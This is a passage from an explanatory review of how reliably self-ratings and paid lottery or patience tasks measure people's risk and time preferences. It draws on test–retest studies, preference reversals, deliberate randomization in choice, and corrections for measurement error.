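Both studies suggest that self-ratings and lottery tasks mostly do not measure the same preference, so a researcher cannot simply use the more reliable one. The table shows how strongly different measures correlated when people took them at about the same time.

| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity with propensity | 0.20 | 0.41 |
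| Frequency with frequency | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural with behavioural | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Propensity with frequency | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Propensity with behavioural | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Frequency with behavioural | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures. Even the behavioural tasks hardly correlate with one another. Frey and colleagues ranked all 1,507 participants from the boldest to the most cautious on each task, then averaged each person's ranks. The averages were bunched almost as tightly as if the ranks had been random. If the tasks had measured one preference well, some people would have averaged near the top and others near the bottom.

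Measurement noise explains only some of the disagreement between propensity and behavioural measures. With reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, the attenuation formula predicts that two measures of exactly the same preference would correlate at $\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.39. The observed correlation is at most about 0.1, which implies a correlation of at most about 0.26 between the true values. Noise is an even weaker explanation for the disagreement between propensity and frequency measures. Both types are fairly reliable, so they would correlate at about 0.60 if they measured the same preference.

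These are rough calculations from averages, but the more detailed analyses support them. Bagaïni and colleagues tested whether pairs of reliable measures agree better than pairs of unreliable ones, and found that reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in agreement. Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation for measurement error, and the gap between the tasks and the self-reports remained. They treat the corrected figures with caution because dividing by a very low reliability can greatly inflate a correlation.

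Measures disagree partly because they cover different parts of life. How much a person drinks each week need not go with her willingness to buy shares. Bagaïni and colleagues found that whether two measures concerned the same domain explained 11.2% of the variation in how well they agreed, and whether they were of the same type explained another 7.5%. Differences in domain can explain less of the disagreement among behavioural tasks, since nearly all of them concern money.

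Self-ratings are more reliable than lottery tasks, but that does not make them better measures of what lottery tasks measure. A bank that replaced a lottery task with a 0–10 rating would get more consistent answers from its clients, but it would be sorting them by something largely different.

### Does payment make choices more repeatable?

Neither study isolates the effect of money. Frey and colleagues compared unpaid self-descriptions with mostly paid tasks, and Bagaïni and colleagues put paid and hypothetical tasks in one category. A fairer test would compare paid and unpaid versions of the same kind of choice.

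Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed studies that repeated such choices with the same people. They saw no clear difference in stability between paid and hypothetical choices. The table below groups the correlations they list. "Patience" here means willingness to wait for a larger reward, and "social preferences" covers behaviour such as giving, trusting and cooperating in games.

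| Preference | Paid choices | Hypothetical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.20 to 0.68 (3 studies) | −0.38 to 0.63 (10 studies) |
| Patience | 0.00 to 0.75 (5 studies) | 0.33 to 0.68 (1 study) |
| Social preferences | −0.15 to 0.69 (3 studies) | none |

The lowest figure for risk comes from a study of just 23 American farmers. Without it, the figures for hypothetical choices range from 0.13 to 0.63, close to the range for paid ones. This is evidence against the idea that people answer hypothetical questions at random because nothing is at stake.

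This evidence is not very strong, however. Chuang and Schechter list eight studies of paid risk choices, but only three have a correlation that can be compared with the others, and the largest of those three had 124 participants. The studies also differ in their questions, populations and intervals, any of which could hide an effect of payment. The distinction between hypothetical and paid studies is not always clear either. One of the highest correlations among the hypothetical studies, 0.55 in a group of business students, comes from an experiment by Schoemaker and Hershey. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos note that some of those students could earn $10 for answering consistently, which gave them a reason to remember their earlier answers.

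Chuang and Schechter warn that all of these correlations may be too high. Researchers who repeat an experiment and find no correlation are less likely to write it up, and journals are less likely to accept the paper if they do. This would inflate the correlations for both paid and hypothetical choices, so the comparison between them is less affected than the correlations themselves.

The review also includes a small comparison of paid choices with self-ratings. Lönnqvist and colleagues had 43 German students repeat Holt and Laury's paid lottery menu after about a year, and the two sets of choices correlated at only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos report that the same students' self-ratings of risk taking were very stable. This fits Frey and colleagues' result. Together, that result and the review suggest that repeatability depends more on whether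 people rate themselves or choose between options than on whether the choice is paid.

### Patience

Paid choices are much more stable when they measure patience than when they measure risk preferences. Chuang and Schechter's review includes a study by Kirby, who offered American students real choices between money now and more money later. Over intervals of one month to a year, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, about as high as those for Frey and colleagues' self-descriptions. Kirby's samples were small, with 46 to 81 students. Dean and Sautmann found correlations of 0.61 to 0.67 among 961 people in Mali, but over only a week. Wölbert and Riedl tested the same 53 Dutch students twice, five to ten weeks apart, and found correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 for patience and 0.36 to 0.68 for risk.

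Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, tested paid patience choices outside the university, among people with low to moderate incomes who came to a Boston centre for free help with their taxes. Each participant made 22 choices between $50 at a later date and a smaller sum, from $14 to $49, at an earlier one. One participant in ten received the outcome of one of their choices, as a money order in the post. The researchers offered the same choices in 2007 and 2008, and 203 people took part in both years and gave logically consistent answers each time.

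These people made the same choice 73% of the time, and their choices in the two years correlated at 0.46. Some of this agreement would arise even if everyone were equally patient, because nearly anyone finds $49 now more tempting than $14 now. Meier and Sprenger simulated a population with identical preferences and the amount of random error they had estimated from their data. The simulated choices correlated at only 0.09, so most of the real correlation seems to come from lasting differences between people.

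Other summaries of the same answers look less stable. Economists often use such choices to estimate how much extra weight a person gives to immediate rewards and how quickly rewards lose value with each month of delay. The correlations for these two estimates were 0.36 and 0.25. Both estimates depend on only three points at which a person switches from the earlier to the later payment, so one careless answer can change them a lot.

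Meier and Sprenger also asked some participants to rate their general willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale. Among the 113 who answered in both years, the ratings correlated at 0.58 across years, while the same people's paid patience choices correlated at 0.49. This gap is much smaller than the one between self-ratings and tasks in Frey and colleagues' study, although here the ratings concern risk and the choices concern patience.

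The 203 people are also not a random sample. Those who returned were older, better educated and earned more than those who did not. Leaving out people with inconsistent answers probably also made the choices look more stable. Poorer and less educated groups may give less stable answers. In Kirby and colleagues' study of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people in Bolivia, test–retest correlations for patience, measured by choices with real payments, ranged from almost zero to 0.46.

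Still, these results count against a general claim that choices for money repeat poorly. Chuang and Schechter suggest that patience tasks may repeat better than lottery tasks because they tend to be simpler.

### Trust and generosity in Paraguay

Chuang and Schechter added evidence from villages in Paraguay, where researchers had visited some of the same people more than once between 2002 and 2010. The surveys asked, for instance, what share of the people in their village they trusted, and included hypothetical questions about risk and patience. In paid games, participants divided a sum of money between themselves and another household, sometimes anonymously and sometimes with their identity revealed.

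| Measure | Years | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in people in the village (survey) | 2002 and 2007 | 0.14 | 123 |
| Trust in people in the village (survey) | 2002 and 2010 | 0.44 | 39 |
| Trust in people in the village (survey) | 2007 and 2009 | 0.53 | 49 |
| Trust in people in the village (survey) | 2007 and 2010 | 0.25 | 119 |
| Anonymous gift (paid) | 2007 and 2009 | −0.11 | 41 |
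| Gift with the giver's identity revealed (paid) | 2007 and 2009 | 0.05 | 41 |
| Patience (hypothetical) | 2007 and 2009 | 0.43 | 49 |
| Risk (hypothetical) | 2007 and 2009 | −0.06 | 49 |

Chuang and Schechter conclude that survey measures of social preferences are quite stable and that experimental measures are not. The survey answers were more stable. Across 14 comparisons of questions about trust, retaliation and buying stolen goods, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.53, and 11 were statistically significant. But these correlations are modest, especially compared with those for the self-ratings of risk in Berlin.

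The evidence that paid generosity is unstable is weaker than it looks in the table. With about 40 people, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is roughly 0.3 in either direction, so moderate stability is still possible. Behaviour was more consistent in larger groups that played different games in 2002 and 2007. Among 103 people, those who had sent more money to a stranger in the first game also tended to give more in the second, with correlations of 0.30 for anonymous gifts and 0.35 for gifts under their own name. It would be odd if generosity carried over between different games five years apart but not between nearly identical games two years apart, so the near-zero correlations seem more likely to be due to chance.

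The survey questions and the games also measured slightly different things. Someone who says she trusts half her village is partly reporting what her neighbours are like, which may change less than her own generosity. The results for patience and risk both come from hypothetical questions, so payment cannot explain why patience repeated reasonably well and risk did not repeat at all. Many villagers seem to have misunderstood the risk question.

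In both Boston and Paraguay, the researchers checked whether events in people's lives explained the changes in their answers. Meier and Sprenger used tax records to track changes in income, unemployment and family size, but these predicted very little of the change in answers. Chuang and Schechter found that income, theft and illness were mostly unrelated to people's answers, although people gave less in the games after more illness in the household. These results suggest that the answers changed because of noise rather than a real shift in preferences, but preferences could also have changed for reasons that neither team recorded.

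### Stable averages and changing individuals

Averages stayed stable in both paid and unpaid measures while individual answers changed. In Boston, the share of people who chose to wait for the $50 was almost the same in both years at every price, even though individuals changed more than a quarter of their choices. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos collected unpaid survey answers from parents at two schools in Athens. The average rating of patience, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.6 in 2013, 6.7 in 2014 and 6.5 in 2015, but only 18 of the 80 people who answered every year gave the same rating all three times.

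In their smaller groups, who answered in only two consecutive years, about 30% of people gave exactly the same rating of their patience both times, and 41% did so for their willingness to take risks. When asked how much of a hypothetical €100,000 prize they would invest in a risky lottery, 57.5% repeated their answer. But most people wanted to invest little or nothing, so many of these matches would have occurred even if people's two answers had been unrelated.

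Such low rates of exact repetition are compatible with the high correlations for self-ratings. The Athenians' risk ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If ratings with that spread correlate at 0.68, as the propensity measures did in Berlin, the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. A shift from 5 to 7 would then be ordinary, even with the most repeatable type of measure that Frey and colleagues tested. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos acknowledge that they cannot tell whether such shifts are changes in preference or measurement error.

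## Why do incentivized choices repeat poorly?

Someone who picks a different lottery a year later may have become more cautious. People also often switch within the hour, when a change of preference is a much less likely explanation, which suggests that their choices are noisy. But noise alone cannot explain why paid tasks repeat worse than self-ratings, since ratings are noisy too. People may differ too little on the tasks, the tasks may be too short or confusing, or self-ratings may draw on much more of a person's life.

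### The same choice within an hour

*Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 166 people made the same 50 choices between two gambles four times in one session. Outcomes ranged from a loss of £1 to a gain of £5. Afterwards, a computer played out one of the gambles each participant had chosen and added the result to their pay. The 155 participants who passed an attention check made the same choice in 80.7% of comparisons between rounds. People who picked their preferred gamble 89% of the time in every choice would show about the same rate.

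The gambles someone has just seen might influence the next choice, because a prize of £3 can look small after several of £5. Spicer and colleagues tested this by using one order of gambles in the first and third rounds and another in the second and fourth. Choices matched no better between rounds with the same order than between rounds with different orders, so this source of inconsistency seems unimportant.

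Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, analysed 100 choices of this kind that participants made on two separate occasions. About a quarter of the choices changed. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 19% that changed within a single session, because the two experiments used different gambles, but it suggests that much of the inconsistency between sessions is already present within one.

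People are inconsistent mainly when neither option is clearly better. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, showed 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries, each three times, with other questions in between. Four of the pairs were hard, with no obvious winner. In one of these, the first lottery paid $1.90 with a 75% chance and $3.85 otherwise, while the second offered an even chance of $0.80 or $4.70. Between 39% and 51% of the students switched at least once on each hard pair, compared with at most 6% on each of the six pairs with an obvious winner. 90% of the students switched on at least one pair.

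A lottery menu locates a person's preference by finding the row where the two options seem about equally good to her. This is a problem for menu designers because the person's choices are least consistent at that row.

### Do people switch on purpose?

Agranov and Ortoleva then told the students that they would see some questions repeated, and showed them seven of the pairs three times in a row. The students could hardly have forgotten their previous answer, yet 71% still switched at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had switched said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. During the first part, 29% had paid 5 cents at least once to let a simulated coin decide for them. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate mixing was the main reason for inconsistent choices in their data.

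*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can choose inconsistently without intending to, because they judge the value of each option with some error. This error matters most when the options are close in value. In the experiment, 103 students in Zurich made 37 paid choices between pairs of lotteries four times each, with other choices in between. They then saw each pair again and could set the chance of getting either lottery at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If they had varied their earlier choices on purpose, how often they chose each lottery should have resembled the chances they set later.

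In 945 cases a student selected a genuine mixture, but the student's earlier choices had the same proportions in only 15% of them. Random mixing would not always produce an exact match, but students who randomized each of the four choices with suitable probabilities would have matched about 40% of the time. Deliberate mixing is therefore a poor explanation for most switches between repetitions that are far apart.

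Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to mix their choices when they know about the repetitions, although announcing the repetitions may also hint that the experimenter wants varied answers. Willingness to randomize also depends on its cost. In another experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, participants took a coin flip only 4.5% of the time when they had to pay for it. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead charged a small amount for picking a specific option and nothing for a random draw, and most participants knowingly left choices to chance. Someone nearly indifferent between the options would behave in both ways, because she would pay little either to randomize or to avoid it.

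*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview, presents the desire to randomize as one cause of inconsistent choices, alongside mistakes and changing preferences. It also describes a case with larger stakes, in which German university applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, knowing that only one, drawn at random, would count. Of these applicants, 14% submitted inconsistent rankings without any strategic reason to do so.

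Whichever account of intentions is right, a person can keep switching between two close options without changing her mind, and she loses little by switching. A researcher who counts her choices will still record a different score.

### Tasks on which people hardly differ

The students almost always repeated their answers to the easy pairs, but those pairs would be useless for ranking the students by boldness because nearly everyone picks the same option. In 2018 Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner called a more general version of this problem the reliability paradox. Experimental psychologists favour tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way, such as the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of the word "green" when it is printed in red. A uniform effect is easy to detect in a group average. But a test–retest correlation depends on differences between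 people, so a task that demonstrates an effect very well can still be very poor at ranking individuals.

Suppose four people do two tasks on two occasions, and every score is one point above or below the person's true value. The true values are 4, 4, 6 and 6 on task A and 2, 2, 8 and 8 on task B.

| | Task A, first | Task A, second | Task B, first | Task B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
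| Ben | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Dan | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test–retest correlation | | 0.5 | | 0.9 |

On both tasks, Anna and Ben repeat their scores, Carla drops by two points, and Dan rises by two. Each person is therefore equally consistent on both, and Task A has the lower correlation only because the four people's true values are closer together on that task. This smaller spread would also make Task A's estimate of the average in a larger population more precise.

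*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* found something similar. Zhu, Shou and Smithson gave online participants several tasks about an uncertain chance of winning $100, which forecasters could place only between 30% and 70%. One task measured each person's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that seemed as good as the uncertain chance. Another measured the matching probability, a known chance of winning $100 that seemed equally good. Participants received a flat fee, so their choices were hypothetical. The researchers retested 268 people after nine days.

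Matching probabilities had a lower test–retest correlation than certainty equivalents (0.20 versus 0.56) because people differed much less on them, even though each person's answers changed less. The spreads that Zhu and colleagues report imply that the change in a person's answer had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for matching probabilities and about $17 for certainty equivalents. The scales are comparable, since each percentage point adds $1 to the average winnings. The standard deviation across people was about 9 points for matching probabilities and about $18 for certainty equivalents.

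In 2019 Ayse Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They compared questionnaires and tasks that measure self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour to meet long-term goals. The questionnaires repeated well but the tasks did not, both in earlier research and in their own retest. They concluded that this was because people's scores varied less from one person to another on the tasks.

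This explanation probably works less well for lottery tasks. Holt and Laury designed their ten-row menu to reveal different degrees of caution, not to make everyone behave alike. Scores on Frey and colleagues' tasks varied about as much relative to their average as the self-descriptions did, but they repeated less well, so a good deal of the variation must be error.

### Short and confusing tasks

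Some of this error arises because short tasks collect little information. In the certainty equivalent task, participants first chose between the uncertain option and a sure $50. Those who preferred the sure money next saw $25, and those who preferred the uncertain option saw $75. Further steps narrowed the range until the two options seemed equal or the participant's preference reversed within a $5 interval. If someone who values the uncertain option at $30 mistakenly chooses it over the sure $50, the task will measure her value as at least $50, even if she answers every later question correctly.

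Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which people did each task seven times, with wider and narrower ranges of uncertainty. They then averaged the results. Some participants imagined gambling, and others imagined choosing treatments for hospital patients. The table compares the nine-day test–retest correlations with those the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for seven independent repeats.

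| Task | Single measurement | Average of seven | Predicted for seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Matching probability | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Choice between two uncertain options | 0.26 | 0.31 to 0.33 | 0.71 |

Averaging helped the matching probabilities a great deal and the simple choices hardly at all. Every result fell short of the prediction. The prediction is only rough, because the two experiments had different participants and partly different questions, but people also seem to settle on a way of answering for the session, follow it fairly consistently, and settle on a somewhat different one the next time. Within a session, people's seven answers to the first two tasks agreed well with one another, which implied a reliability of around 0.8 or more for their average. Yet these averages correlated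 at only 0.50 to 0.75 with the averages from nine days later. Asking more questions in the same sitting cannot average out this change between sessions.

Spicer and colleagues found that people's choices became more consistent with practice. The choices did not move closer to the gambles with the higher average payout, or to those that are best under the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Instead, people increasingly followed simple rules of thumb. A longer task could therefore make scores more repeatable partly because participants learn a shortcut.

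Confusion can bias a score as well as make it noisier. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, describe a task in which the riskier option has the higher average payout in seven of ten choices. Someone who cares only about the average payout picks the safer option three times, while someone who chooses at random picks it about five times and so appears risk-averse. The random chooser's score would also typically change by a couple of points between tests. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues pooled 62 correlations from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. They attribute the apparent links in individual studies to tasks of this kind, on which people with lower cognitive ability make more errors.

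Choice tasks can be more reliable than this. In *Measuring time and risk preferences*, Wölbert and Riedl report high reliability and remarkable stability for two tasks measuring patience and attitudes to risk. Their best retest correlations matched the average for self-descriptions in Frey and colleagues' study. However, the sample was small and students may find lotteries easier than most people do, so these results are not a good guide to what a household survey would find. The students' choices in the tasks also correlated well with their reports of their financial decisions, but hardly at all with their decisions in other important areas of life.

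### What a self-rating draws on

A lottery task records how someone chooses between a few sums of money in one session, whereas a self-rating may draw on many risks the person has taken over the years. If the rating does average over those experiences, the chance influences on each one largely cancel out, as random errors do when researchers average repeated tasks. Answers to a single question could then be more stable on retest than a series of lottery choices.

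Some evidence suggests that people answer in this way. Arslan and colleagues' respondents often mentioned risks they had taken when they explained their ratings, and people who read those explanations made judgements that agreed somewhat with the ratings. But a rating need not cover all of life to repeat well. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-ratings limited to a single domain, such as work or recreation, were also fairly reliable.

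Ratings may also be more stable because people repeat a self-image. A woman who thinks of herself as cautious can circle 3 every time without recalling anything she has done, and would keep circling it even if she had started to take more risks. Or she may remember that she circled 3 last time. One number is easier to remember than dozens of lottery choices, so in a quick retest, memory would tend to make the rating more consistent than the choices.

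Participants may also repeat choices because they remember them. Zhu and colleagues describe a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 85% of participants showed consistent risk preferences after two months, but only 57% showed consistent attitudes to unknown probabilities. Duersch and colleagues suggested that attitudes to unknown probabilities were less consistent because participants could not recall their earlier decisions. If so, memory may explain some of the consistency in other choice tasks.

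Memory is unlikely to explain stability over the many years that Bagaïni and colleagues' panels cover, but a self-image could easily last that long. That self-image could also be accurate, since someone may think of herself as cautious because she has usually been cautious. A retest cannot show whether it is accurate. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people's ratings change when their behaviour does.

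### Asking twice to correct for error

A researcher who cannot make a measure less noisy may still be able to estimate how much the noise distorts her results. In 2019 Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv proposed doing this with duplicate measures. Participants answer two versions of the same question, which gives two scores, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with the same true value but separate errors.

Suppose that people whose true score is one point higher invest $100 more in shares, and that each score has a reliability of 0.5. An ordinary regression on $X_1$ would find a difference of only $50 per point, because half of the variation in $X_1$ is error. The second score reveals the problem. People who score one point higher on $X_2$ invest $50 more on average, but they also score only half a point higher on $X_1$. Dividing $50 by 0.5 gives the correct $100. In general, if $Y$ is the amount invested,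 the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, X_1)}$$

The errors drop out of both covariances because they are unrelated to each other and to $Y$. The full method also swaps the roles of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and combines the two estimates to make full use of both measurements. Duplicates can also be used to correct a correlation, because they provide the reliabilities for the attenuation formula.

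In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured 21 kinds of economic behaviour in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They used real payments wherever possible and measured many of the behaviours twice. Some measures agreed closely. For example, people who disliked unknown probabilities also tended to dislike compound lotteries, whose prizes are further lotteries.

Other disagreements remained after the correction. Measures of caution about ordinary lotteries fell into two groups, one linked to the price at which people would sell a lottery ticket and the other to the price they would pay for one. The measures within each group were closely related, but the two groups were largely independent. So noise cannot be the only reason paid measures of risk preference disagree, and some of them seem to measure different things.

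Like the attenuation formula, this method leaves each person's score as noisy as before. It also removes only the errors that differ between the two duplicates. If participants answer both in the same session, the method treats a passing mood or a temporary way of answering as part of the preference. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest this could matter, since people's answers agreed much better within a session than after nine days.

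### Money, length, generality and self-report

Payment probably explains very little of the gap in stability between self-ratings and paid choices. Chuang and Schechter's review found no clear difference in stability between paid and hypothetical choices, and responses to Zhu and colleagues' hypothetical tasks were about as stable as those to many paid ones. Larger prizes do not seem to make people consistent either. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the stakes of one hard pair of options by ten, half of the participants still gave different answers across three consecutive repetitions.

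The length of the tasks matters more. The average behavioural task in Frey and colleagues' study would need about two and a half times as many independent choices to be as stable as the self-descriptions. The survey tasks in Bagaïni and colleagues' data would need nearly five times as many. Certainty equivalents were as stable as self-ratings when people gave seven of them, although they were retested over only nine days. Simple choices between two uncertain options were much less stable. Lengthening a task can therefore close the gap in some cases, provided that the extra questions measure more than how a person happened to answer in that session.

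But length cannot explain why self-ratings do so well, because most of them consist of a single question. The remaining advantage must come from their generality or from self-report itself. Generality across domains is probably the smaller part, since ratings of one domain also repeat well. Self-report may repeat well because people know their own past or because they are attached to a self-image, and nobody has convincingly separated the two. None of these experiments varied payment, length, generality and self-report together, so any division of the gap among them is a judgement. A researcher who wants more repeatable choices should probably spend her budget on more questions, spread over several days, before larger prizes.

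## Does the format of the question matter more than the passage of time?

A retest normally repeats the same question after some time. Researchers can also ask about the same preference in two ways on the same day, so any difference between the answers is unlikely to come from a change in the preference over time. For risky choices, changing the format seems to affect answers more than waiting six months. For public goods, such as cleaner rivers, there is less evidence because few surveys have varied both format and time.

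### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet (the P bet) had a high probability of winning, and the other (the $ bet) had a larger prize.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
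| $ bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Both tasks were hypothetical.

Suppose a student chooses the P bet but later asks $4 for it and $6 for the $ bet. Her choice implies that she prefers the P bet, while her prices imply that she prefers the $ bet. This is a *preference reversal*. It violates procedure invariance, the assumption in standard economic theory that different ways of asking about a preference should give the same ranking. Acting on both answers could cost her money. If she owned the $ bet, she would swap it for the P bet and sell that for $4. If she were also willing to buy back the $ bet at her own price of $6, she would end up with the bet she started with and $2 less.

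Reversals were common in all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments:

| Participants | Type of price | Payment | Priced the $ bet higher after choosing the P bet | Priced the P bet higher after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Hypothetical | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Hypothetical | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness should produce errors in both directions, but most of the reversals went one way. In the first experiment, students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, and these ratings were just as high when the students later reversed. In the third, the experimenters reminded participants of their earlier answers, invited them to reconsider, and then played the bets for money. That experiment was very small, but Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas too (*Response-Induced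 Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people set a price. In their account, people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not far enough, which inflates the price of the bet with the larger prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs with varying prizes and losses, supports this explanation. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more people gave the $ bet the higher price (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no correlation with which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected the choices but not the prices.

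In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) tested two other explanations. One is that people really do choose in a circle, preferring the $ bet to a sure $5, the sure $5 to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet. The other is that the reversals come from noise, which need not be symmetric. A wider range of prices is plausible for the $ bet, so an unsure person can more easily price it too high.

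Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose repeatedly between each bet and various sure amounts, and inferred the bet's value from the amount at which they switched. These inferred values mostly agreed with people's direct choices between bets. When the same people stated their prices directly, the usual reversals returned, so circular choices and noise in choosing can't explain most of the effect. People were fairly consistent within each format, but the two formats gave different answers. Retesting choices and prices separately could show that both are stable without revealing this disagreement.

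### Preferences formed while answering

Many psychologists conclude from such results that people often have *constructed preferences*, which they form as they answer, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. A request for a price draws attention to amounts of money, so the prize counts for more. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, by Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh, contrasts this view with the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996. Plott argued that people's first answers to an unfamiliar question can be impulsive, but that they learn what they want through practice, feedback and real consequences.

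A high retest correlation does not show whether people discover their preferences or construct them when asked, because a question that makes the same things salient each time may lead people to construct the same preference. The effect of experience distinguishes the two views more clearly. If people are discovering their preferences, their answers should become steadier with experience and more consistent across question formats. Neither change need occur if they construct a preference each time and then forget it.

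Preference construction also has limits. Nearly everyone would choose a sure $10 over a sure $1 in any format. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets with almost equal average payouts, so the format could easily affect the choice.

### Six risk tasks in one morning

Data from Frey and colleagues' 1,507 participants provide a broader test. In a separate analysis published in 2017, members of the same team used three methods to compare people's answers on six of the paid tasks, all of which participants completed in one morning.

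The first was the level of risk taking. The researchers classified people as risk-seeking or risk-averse by comparing their choices with those of someone who cares only about the average payout. Nobody was risk-seeking when pumping up a simulated balloon, but 79% were in a card game where players turn over cards until they stop or hit a losing card. Only 13% of participants were classified the same way in all six tasks, barely more than would be expected by chance.

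The second was the ranking of participants from most to least cautious. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with a median of 0.11. The highest was between two tasks that both used lists of lottery choices, so the rankings matched more closely when the formats were similar, but the match was still weak.

Finally, the researchers checked whether people's underlying preferences were consistent across three of the tasks by fitting a model from prospect theory, a psychological theory of risky choice. One of its parameters is loss aversion, or how heavily people weigh a loss compared with an equal gain. For the median participant, losses counted 1.36 and 1.64 times as much as gains in two lottery tasks, but only 0.43 times as much in the card game. People's parameters in one task hardly correlated with their parameters in another. Differences in numeracy and measurement error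 explained little of the inconsistency.

Frey and colleagues' behavioural scores correlated at 0.46 on average when people repeated the same task after six months. If two different tasks with that reliability measured the same preference, the attenuation formula predicts that their scores would also correlate at about 0.46. The median correlation between different tasks was 0.11, even though people did them within hours of each other. By this rough comparison, switching tasks changed how people ranked by boldness far more than waiting six months did.

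These tasks differ in more than format, however. Participants had to learn the odds from experience in the balloon task but were told them in the lottery tasks. Some tasks may measure different things, as the low agreement among Bagaïni and colleagues' 358 measures also suggests.

### Could half the answers be random?

Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022), in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, propose that many people disagree with themselves because they answer at random. They put hypothetical questions about pensions to 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers, using three methods:

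- People picked one of four pensions, ranging from almost no risk to a considerable risk.
- They made five successive choices between a riskier and a safer pension, with each pair depending on their earlier answers.
- They divided €10,000 in vouchers between next year and a later date.

Goossens and colleagues converted the answers into a common coefficient, where 0 means indifference to risk and higher numbers mean more caution. The median was 3.11 for the first method, 5.55 for the second and 0.23 for the third.

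They then simulated 10,000 people, each with one fixed attitude to risk, and had some answer at random. They measured consistency in two ways. One was how much a person's rank varied across the methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other was how many of the two more detailed methods gave a coefficient within the range implied by the person's choice among the four pensions.

| | Average variation in a person's rank | Average number of matches out of 2 |
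|---|---|---|
| Pension fund members | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Simulation with no random answers | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| Simulation with 50% random answers | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Simulation with only random answers | 0.25 | 0.49 |

With 50% random answers, the simulation reproduces the variation in ranks almost exactly but produces too many matches. Reproducing the number of matches would require more than half of the answers to be random, so Goossens and colleagues conclude that the share of random answers is at least 50%.

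The simulation shows that random answers could cause this much inconsistency, but not that they did, because it assumes that each person has a single attitude to risk that all three methods would reveal if the person answered carefully. People who answered carefully, but whose attitude to risk depended on the question, could produce the same averages.

Random answering also explains the correlations between the methods poorly. If half of the answers to each method were random, the correlations should be similarly weak for all three pairs of methods. But the two methods that used risky pensions had a rank correlation of 0.46, while the voucher task had a correlation of 0.01 with each of them. The vouchers involved no risk. The researchers inferred attitudes to risk from how evenly people spread guaranteed payments over time, which works only if the theory linking the two is correct. It seems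 more likely that the voucher task measured something else than that people answered it carelessly, especially since they reported being about equally sure of their answers to all three methods.

Confusion probably still explains some of the inconsistency. White-collar workers, younger members and people with higher incomes gave more consistent answers, which would make sense if some of the others found the questions difficult. A retest could help to distinguish confusion from an effect of format, because random answers would not repeat, whereas preferences that depend on the format would repeat within each method and still differ between methods.

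### Asking what a public good is worth

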